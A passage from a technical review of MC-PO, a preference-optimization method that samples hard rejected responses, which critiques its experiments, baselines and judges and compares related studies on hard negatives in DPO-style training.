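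In the same experiment, the authors removed candidates, starting with the highest-ranked. The kernel and Max both got worse as the better responses were removed. When only the lowest-ranked response is left, every rule picks it, which amounts to the common heuristic of rejecting the worst response. This did worse than the kernel with five candidates, which is evidence against the heuristic. But removing responses this way lowers both their number and their quality, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of choosing among responses from the benefit of having better ones to reject.

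The candidate counts are also slightly inconsistent. Pairing the chosen response with five candidates should enlarge the dataset fivefold, not fourfold. Removing ranks two and three from Nectar leaves four candidates, where the authors count three. These are probably slips, but they leave some doubt about how many candidates the kernel had.

### A near-copy among the candidates

DPO can fail when the two responses in a pair are almost identical, because lowering the probability of one also lowers that of the other. To test MC-PO on such pairs, Chen and colleagues swapped two random tokens in each chosen response and added the altered copy to the candidates for rejection. When DPO always rejected this copy, its win rates were only 1.08% on AlpacaEval and 3.17% on Arena-Hard. When it rejected a random candidate from the enlarged set, they were 23.62% and 50.51%. MC-PO's were 28.98% and 58.09%.

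MC-PO is robust to noise, as the authors claim, only in comparison with DPO. The near-copies lowered MC-PO's scores by about 7 points on AlpacaEval and 6 on Arena-Hard, and lowered DPO's by about 10 on each.

It is also unclear why MC-PO did better. The paper's explanation is that the kernel picks candidates that are hard in meaning and avoids those that merely look similar. But a near-copy shares almost all its tokens with the chosen response, so training should raise or lower the two together and leave them with similar log-ratios. The swap makes the text less probable under both the trained policy and the reference policy, so most of the effect cancels. In the earlier example, with five candidates at log-ratios from −20 to −200 and the chosen response at zero, a near-copy that is also at zero would come up in about 32% of the kernel's draws, against 17% for random choice. On this reasoning,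 near-copies should have hurt MC-PO more than DPO.

One possible answer is that the kernel corrects itself. Each time it draws the near-copy, the update trains the policy against the swapped tokens, which lowers the near-copy's log-ratio and makes the kernel less likely to draw it again. Choosing the rejected response at random has no such feedback. A count of how often the kernel drew the near-copy would show whether this happened, but the authors don't report one.

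### The online variant

OnMC-PO replaces the fixed responses with new ones during training. In the preprint's experiments, training has three equal parts. At the start of each part, the current policy writes six responses to every prompt, the 70-billion-parameter Llama picks the best as the chosen response, and the kernel draws the rejected one from the rest.

The preprint motivates online training with the theorem about unbiased gradients, but the theorem doesn't explain why online training helps. OnMC-PO, the online version, improves on MC-PO by 3.9 points on AlpacaEval for Llama-3.1-8B-SFT and by 5.7 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. But it gains a point or less on Arena-Hard with either model, and it makes almost no difference for Mistral.

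Fresh data could help any method, so the fair comparison for OnMC-PO is with online DPO, which rejects a random response from data regenerated in the same way. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, both score 72.63 on AlpacaEval. Offline DPO scored 64.22, so online DPO achieves the same improvement without the kernel. On Arena-Hard, OnMC-PO leads online DPO by 77.71 to 73.28, but online DPO's score is oddly low, below offline DPO's 75.88. Chen and colleagues give no deviations for online DPO, and a tie to the second decimal place is unusual enough that a copying error is possible.

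The 2026 version drops OnMC-PO and its results. It describes MC-PO itself as a hybrid of offline and online training, because the responses are fixed in advance but the current policy helps choose among them. The remaining win rates are identical to those in the preprint.

### Baseline settings

The preprint sets $\beta=0.01$ for every method that uses this constant, which suits DPO. In *LSC-DPO*, Qu, Han and colleagues (2026) trained a similar Llama model with several values and found that DPO's AlpacaEval score, corrected for answer length, fell from 19.2 at $\beta=0.01$ to 8.7 at $\beta=0.1$. The choice of $\beta$ therefore seems reasonably fair to DPO in the comparison with MC-PO.

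It is a poor setting for SimPO, which drops the reference policy and compares the average log-probability per token. Its loss is

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_0|}\log\pi_\theta(y_0\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_1|}\log\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x)-\gamma\right),$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in a response and $\gamma$ is the margin by which the chosen response should win. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), who introduced the method in *SimPO*, recommend a $\beta$ between 2.0 and 2.5 and a $\gamma$ between 0.5 and 1.5. Chen and colleagues used 0.01 and 10.

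With $\beta=2$ and $\gamma=1$, a pair reaches the margin when the chosen response's average log-probability per token is 0.5 higher than the rejected one's. With the Amazon group's values, the difference would have to be 1,000, which no real pair comes near. The gradient weight therefore stays at about $\sigma(10)=0.99995$ for every pair, and SimPO loses the safeguard that DPO's shrinking weight provides. This makes SimPO's low scores in these experiments weak evidence of how well the method works.

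The baseline labelled CPO has the same problem, and it also differs from the original CPO, which, as Meng and colleagues give it, has no margin and doesn't divide by length. The preprint's version is SimPO's loss plus a small term that trains the model to imitate the chosen response. With the gradient weight stuck near one, the extra term only makes the upward push on the chosen response 10% stronger. Yet this CPO beats SimPO by 11 points on AlpacaEval with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. That is a lot for such a small change, so the formula in the preprint may not be the one the group ran.

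Other researchers tune each method separately. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) reports searching $\beta$ from 0.01 to 0.1 for DPO and from 0.3 to 3.0 for SimPO on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The lowest learning rate that the Amazon group tried was $8\times10^{-7}$, while Meng and colleagues trained SimPO on a comparable Mistral model at $3\times10^{-7}$. If DPO on Mistral also needs a rate below $8\times10^{-7}$, that could explain its erratic runs.

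### Judge and benchmarks

The scores are plain win rates, and judges often favour longer answers. AlpacaEval 2 has a length-controlled score that corrects for this, but the Amazon group didn't report it. The correction can change a ranking. In Meng and colleagues' tests on a Mistral chat model, CPO beat DPO by 28.8 to 24.9 on plain win rate but lost by 23.8 to 26.8 after length control. The Amazon group did instruct their judge to ignore length, but they don't report answer lengths, so readers can't check whether the instruction worked.

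There is a particular reason to check answer lengths for MC-PO. A log-ratio is a sum over tokens, so if training lowers the probability of the candidates in general, long candidates will tend to have the lowest log-ratios. The kernel would then choose short responses as the rejected ones more often and push the policy towards longer answers. This is a conjecture, but average answer lengths would be enough to test it.

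The choice of judge can also reverse the verdict on whether preference training helped. Arena-Hard's official judge was a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI has since retired, so Qu and colleagues rescored a set of released Llama-3-8B models with GPT-4.1. Under the old judge, the starting model had won 3.3% of comparisons and its DPO-trained version 15.9%. Under GPT-4.1, the figures were 26.4% and 16.3%, and every preference-trained model they rescored did worse than the starting model. The MC-PO experiments also use a substitute judge, and their results include no scores for the starting models, so they don't show how much any of the methods improved on its starting point.

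Researchers still regularly use both benchmarks for this kind of work. *Uniform Information Density-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) cites a rank correlation of 0.98 between AlpacaEval 2 and Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on anonymous models' answers. It too replaces Arena-Hard's judge with an open-weight Llama model. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) reports plain and length-controlled win rates and adds tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics.

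MC-PO was tested only on chat, so the results don't show whether it lowers scores on other tasks, a known side effect of preference training. Meng and colleagues found that DPO cut a Llama-3 chat model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 68.7 to 49.8. Hard negatives could make such losses smaller or larger. All three models in the MC-PO experiments also have only 7 to 8 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether the gains carry over to larger ones.

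Neither version of the paper links to code, and the official AAAI record lists none. Anyone who wants to repeat the experiments has to rebuild the kernel from its description and guess the details the description leaves out.

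## What other studies find about hard rejected responses

MC-PO rests on the idea that a model learns more from rejected responses that are hard to tell from good ones. Other groups have tested this idea with their own methods, and their results seem to conflict. Some trained better models by seeking out hard examples, while others did so by removing them. This is partly because nearly every group measures hardness differently.

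### What counts as hard

In MC-PO, a rejected response is hard if its implicit reward is high, so the same response can become harder or easier as the policy changes. *HPS* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the score from an outside reward model, so a hard response is one that a rater would almost have chosen, regardless of its implicit reward. *LLM Alignment as Retriever Optimization* (Jin, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) grades responses by where they come from. The easiest is an answer to an unrelated prompt, and the hardest is a wrong answer that the model itself is likely to write.

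Two other studies measure the difficulty of a whole pair. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (Qi, Xu and Jin, 2025) uses the gap between the two responses' implicit rewards (chosen minus rejected), computed with a model that has already been through preference training. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the DPO loss on pairs that the model hasn't trained on. These two measures are nearly the same because the loss depends only on the gap. The loss is 0.31 for a gap of 1, 0.69 for a gap of 0 and 1.31 for a gap of −1.

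A pair can be hard without a good rejected response, because the chosen response may be poor or the label may be wrong. MC-PO keeps every prompt and its chosen response and varies only the rejected one, so studies that keep or drop whole pairs are less directly relevant to it.

Measures of how hard a response is to reject can diverge widely. *Energy-Based Preference Model Offers Better Offline Alignment than the Bradley-Terry Preference Model* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that, in a model trained with DPO, the implicit rewards of mismatched responses, meaning answers to other prompts, were not much lower than those of ordinary rejected responses. A reader would easily reject a mismatched response, but if one were among MC-PO's candidates, the kernel would treat it as almost as hard as a real attempt.

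### Sampling by an outside reward score

Hard preference sampling, or HPS, is the closest relative of MC-PO among these methods. For each prompt it draws one rejected response with probability

$$q(y_i)=\frac{\exp(\gamma\,\hat r(x,y_i))}{\sum_{j}\exp(\gamma\,\hat r(x,y_j))},$$

where $\hat r$ is the reward model's score and the sum runs over the rejected responses. This is the form of the MC kernel with a fixed outside score in place of the implicit reward. The constant $\gamma$ sets the taste for difficulty, and a negative value favours the worst responses. The derivation assumes that $\gamma$ is above 1, but in the experiments Zou and colleagues raised it from −5 to 5 over the course of training. They therefore tested a move from easy to hard responses, not a constant preference for hard ones.

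They generated 100 responses to each prompt in two datasets about helpfulness and safety, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Their DPO baseline pairs the best response with the worst, so the comparison is with the widest-gap rule and not with random choice. These are the results on HH-RLHF:

| | DPO | DPO with HPS |
|---|---|---|
| Reward margin | 0.349 | 2.723 |
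| Overlap with the preferred answer (BLEU) | 0.230 | 0.232 |
| Score from a second reward model | 0.431 | 0.430 |

The reward margin is the chosen response's log-ratio minus the rejected one's. DPO trains the model to widen this difference, so a high margin mostly shows that training met its objective. Zou and colleagues treat a higher margin as a sign of less harmful output, but it doesn't measure what the model writes. The two measures based on the model's answers barely moved, and on PKU-SafeRLHF the margin hardly changed either, from −5.44 to −5.36.

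The gain in margin also depends on a weak KL penalty. At $\beta=0.1$, the value used in the table, HPS moved the policy further from the reference policy than DPO did, with a KL divergence of 11.8 against 8.5. At $\beta=0.25$ the margins were −0.15 for HPS and −0.21 for DPO, and at $\beta=1$ DPO had a slightly larger margin.

HPS did better with human and machine judges. Twenty people rated answers to 30 prompts on a scale from 1 to 5, and gave HPS an average of 3.93 and DPO 3.82. With a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model as the judge, HPS won on 58.7% of HH-RLHF prompts, lost to DPO on 13.6%, and tied on the rest. This wide margin is hard to reconcile with the equal scores that a reward model gave the two methods.

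HPS's margin exceeded DPO's by 0.43 with five responses per prompt and by 2.37 with 100. A larger pool contains harder responses, so MC-PO's pool of about five may be too small to show its kernel's full effect. However, the reward-model scores stayed flat across pool sizes.

Zou and colleagues also prove an error bound that grows with the number of responses $n$ per prompt, while the bound for a loss that learns the full ranking grows with $n^2$. The first bound is the same for any sampling rule $q$, so it doesn't support hard sampling. Comparing the two upper bounds also doesn't show which method has the smaller error.

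### Wrong answers in mathematics

The cleanest evidence for hard negatives comes from school mathematics. Jin and colleagues trained Mathstral-7B, a model specialized in mathematics, with three rounds of online DPO on the GSM8K problems. The chosen response was always a correct answer. The rejected response came from one of four sources, in order of difficulty:

1. an answer to a random prompt from UltraFeedback
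2. an answer to a different GSM8K problem
3. a wrong answer to the right problem, sampled at temperature 1
4. a wrong answer to the right problem, sampled at temperature 0.7

Test accuracy rose each time the rejected responses were made harder. Mathematics suits such an experiment because even a convincing answer can be judged wrong definitively. In chat data, close pairs are more likely to be mislabeled.

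Only the comparison between the two temperatures resembles MC-PO's task, because all of its candidates answer the right prompt. But a low temperature favours responses that are probable under the current policy, whereas MC-PO favours those with a high log-ratio.

### Easy negatives as a supplement

Hong and colleagues start from maximum likelihood, as MC-PO does, and arrive at different advice. Their work, which Hong and colleagues published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, models the probability that people would rate a response the best of all possible responses:

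$$q_\theta(y\mid x)=\frac{\exp(r_\theta(x,y))}{\sum_{y'}\exp(r_\theta(x,y'))}.$$

This is MC-PO's fitted model without the proposal distribution $\mu$. Hong and colleagues prove that this model has exactly one maximum-likelihood solution. The DPO loss can have several solutions because it doesn't constrain the reward of a response that never appears in a pair.

The sum is again too large to compute, so they approximate it with a loss called energy preference alignment (EPA). EPA has the same form as the RNCE loss, but its negatives include mismatched responses, which need no extra collection because they come from the other prompts in the training batch. They tested EPA on Mistral-7B with UltraFeedback. AlpacaEval 2 scores are win rates in percent, and MT-Bench is scored from 1 to 10.

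| Negatives for each chosen response | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, plain | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 mismatched | 9.37 | 6.74 | 6.57 |
| 1 rejected (DPO) | 17.43 | 15.24 | 7.55 |
| 1 rejected, 2 mismatched | 19.20 | 19.26 | 7.71 |
| 1 rejected, 6 mismatched | 16.63 | 15.78 | 7.57 |
| 3 rejected | 17.30 | 16.25 | 7.50 |
| 3 rejected, 2 mismatched | 22.03 | 21.44 | 7.58 |
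| 3 rejected, 8 mismatched | 24.54 | 23.75 | 7.19 |

Mismatched responses alone barely improve on the starting model, which scored 8.16 and 5.47 on AlpacaEval 2, and this agrees with the GSM8K experiment. Adding them to real rejected responses can help a good deal, but the benefit is uneven. Six mismatched responses are too many with a single rejected response, and the best AlpacaEval score comes with a drop on MT-Bench. The table has no repeated runs, so small differences mean little. Going from one rejected response to three made almost no difference by itself, much as with random rejection in the MC-PO experiments.

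This suggests that hardness isn't the only property of negatives that matters for MC-PO. The normalization constant also covers responses that no one would offer as an answer. MC-PO's candidates are all generated by models as answers to the prompt, so its updates never directly lower the probability of text that doesn't match the prompt. Adding a few easy negatives might therefore improve its estimate, but none of these studies tested that combination.

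### Keeping or dropping difficult pairs

Gao and colleagues make the strongest case against difficult examples. They split a dataset in half, trained a model with DPO on each half, and computed its loss on the pairs in the other half. They did this for three splits and averaged each pair's three losses to measure its difficulty. Difficulty in this sense is fairly stable, since the models learned the pairs in much the same order over 40 runs with four models and varying subsets of the data.

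They then trained four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, either on all the pairs or only on the easier ones. On UltraFeedback, including the harder half lowered the win rate by 9.4 points. Ordering the easy pairs by difficulty rather than at random made little difference, so the benefit came from leaving out the hard ones.

Gao and colleagues' finished method, Selective DPO, keeps the easiest half of UltraFeedback. On AlpacaEval 2, it scored 28.9% with Mistral-7B, compared with 12.5% for DPO, and 25.3% with Llama-3-8B, compared with 15.5% for DPO. The real effect is probably smaller, because they took the DPO scores from Meng and colleagues' SimPO paper instead of running DPO in their own set-up. Selective DPO also tends to produce longer answers. With length control, its lead falls to 12.0 points on Mistral and 6.7 on Llama, which is still large.

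Wrong labels are an obvious possible cause. Gao and colleagues tested this by swapping the chosen and rejected responses in the hardest 40% of pairs. This didn't help, so they concluded that label noise isn't the main cause. But swapping also wouldn't help if about half of those labels were wrong, because it would correct that half and make the other half wrong. The test rules out that most of the labels are wrong, but many still could be.

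The paper's explanation is that difficult pairs exceed the model's capacity. As evidence, it reports training Qwen 2.5 models of three sizes on a smaller dataset of about 7,000 pairs, adding pairs from easy to hard. The 3-billion-parameter model did best with the easiest 64% of the pairs, and the 14-billion-parameter model with the easiest 81%. If this trend continues, a large model could use nearly all the difficult pairs, and results from 7- and 8-billion-parameter models would understate how useful those pairs are.

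Qi and colleagues did the reverse and kept the 10% of pairs with the smallest gaps. They used DPO on four datasets to train Tulu-3-8B-SFT, which had not yet had preference training. The table gives plain win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Dataset | All pairs | Random 10% | 10% with the smallest gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 16.52 | 15.49 | 16.74 |
| Skywork | 17.54 | 18.57 | 19.38 |
| UltraFeedback | 16.82 | 17.49 | 19.52 |
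| RLHFlow | 17.93 | 18.13 | 19.44 |

The difficult pairs beat the full data on all four datasets, but a random tenth of the data also beat it on three, so part of the gain comes from training on less data. The difficult pairs score 0.8 to 2.0 points higher than the random tenth, but the table gives no deviations, so it is unclear how much of that difference could be chance. Qi and colleagues also trained separate reward models. In that test, the difficult pairs again beat a random tenth on all four datasets but beat the full data on only one.

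Even here, harder pairs weren't always better. On SHP, a reward model trained on the hardest 10% of pairs reached 70.6% accuracy, but one trained on the hardest 5% reached only 62.8%. A shortage of data is an unlikely explanation, because 5% of SHP is about 19,000 pairs, and 6,100 difficult pairs from UltraFeedback were enough for 73.3%. The very hardest pairs in SHP are probably bad examples. Qi and colleagues rank gaps by their signed value, so the pairs at the top of their list are those in which the scoring model prefers the rejected response, and wrong labels should be most common there.

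### Pairs that are too alike

A rejected response can also be hard because it resembles the chosen one, and the risk in that case is better understood. If the chosen response's log-ratio falls to −20 and the rejected one's falls to −60, the DPO loss improves as much as if the chosen one's had risen by 40 and the rejected one's had not changed. Training can therefore reduce the loss while making the chosen response less likely.

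In *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024), Razin, Malladi and colleagues call this likelihood displacement. The lost probability can go to responses that mean the opposite. They found that training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" can sharply raise the probability of "Yes". When they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%.

They traced the effect to the model's hidden embeddings, the internal vectors from which it predicts each token. With $H_0$ and $H_1$ as the sums of these vectors over the chosen and the rejected response, pairs with a high value of

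$$\langle H_0,H_1\rangle-\lVert H_0\rVert^2$$

caused the most displacement, and removing them reduced it. MC-PO has no such filter, although near-copies of the chosen response hurt it less than they hurt DPO in the Amazon group's test.

Jin and colleagues found a similar limit when they varied the sampling temperature for chat models. Lower temperatures gave harder negatives and better results, but only down to about 1 for Mistral-7B and 0.9 for Gemma-2-2B. Below that, the responses to a prompt became so alike that the model learned little from the pairs, and performance fell.

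A possible remedy is to change the loss instead of the data. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) keeps difficult pairs but trains on them with a supervised loss, which raises the probability of the chosen response without pushing down that of a similar rejected one. This fits the findings of Gao and colleagues if their difficult pairs contain good chosen responses and the harm comes from the DPO loss.

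### The chosen response

Pan and colleagues question how much the rejected response matters. In their experiments, raising the quality of the chosen responses consistently improved the model, whatever the quality of the rejected ones, while raising the quality of the rejected responses had a limited effect. They argue that a wide contrast between the two responses helps mainly because the chosen response then tends to be better.

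Several of the other studies change the chosen and rejected responses at once, which makes their results harder to interpret. Jin and colleagues found that results improved as the number of responses sampled per prompt rose from four to ten, and they suggest that a larger pool supplies more hard negatives. But their chosen response was the best of the pool, and the best of ten is usually better than the best of four, so the experiment can't separate the effect of harder negatives from the effect of better chosen responses. Their comparison of loss functions has the same problem, because DPO had two responses per prompt and the other losses had four.

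MC-PO's offline experiments don't have this problem, because every method trained on the same chosen responses. Their gains of a few points are consistent with the rejected response having a limited effect. If Pan and colleagues are right, someone with a fixed budget would gain more from finding better chosen responses than from scoring candidates for rejection.

### Which disagreements are real

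The clearest conflict is between Gao and colleagues, who improved results by discarding the hardest pairs, and Qi and colleagues, who improved them by keeping only the hardest. The two groups ranked pairs by nearly the same quantity. Both used UltraFeedback and models of about 8 billion parameters, so neither the data nor model size explains the conflict. The choice of scoring model probably doesn't either, since Qi and colleagues got similar results with three different ones.

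Qi and colleagues included a baseline that they attribute to Gao and colleagues, and on average it did no better than a random 10% of the data. This comparison is inconclusive because they describe the baseline as using a reward model's uncertainty, which Selective DPO does not use, and because they kept only 10% of the data. Gao and colleagues recommend keeping at least half and warn that keeping too little leaves only trivial examples.

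The starting models may explain more, since Tulu-3-8B-SFT had broader training than the models in the other study and, by the capacity argument, should cope with harder pairs. Alternatively, moderately hard pairs may be the most useful, and each group may have removed a different useless extreme. Training both starting models on successive tenths of UltraFeedback, from easiest to hardest, would distinguish these explanations.

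Most of the other conflicts weaken once the definitions are clear. Gao and colleagues' results don't contradict the GSM8K experiment, because they concern discarding difficult pairs, while the experiment concerns choosing a difficult wrong answer to a given problem. MC-PO also chooses a difficult response to a given prompt, but it uses chat data, whose labels are much less certain than those in mathematics. Hong and colleagues' mismatched responses aren't evidence against hard negatives, since they helped only when used alongside real rejected responses.

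Several of these findings also support sampling the rejected response, as MC-PO does, rather than always taking the hardest candidate. The hardest 5% of SHP, the near-identical responses at low temperatures and the pairs that cause likelihood displacement all suggest that the very hardest responses include many bad examples, which a random draw picks less often. In the MC-PO experiments, however, always taking the hardest of five candidates did as well as sampling with the kernel. With so few candidates, the hardest may seldom be a bad example, and sampling may do better only with a much larger pool.
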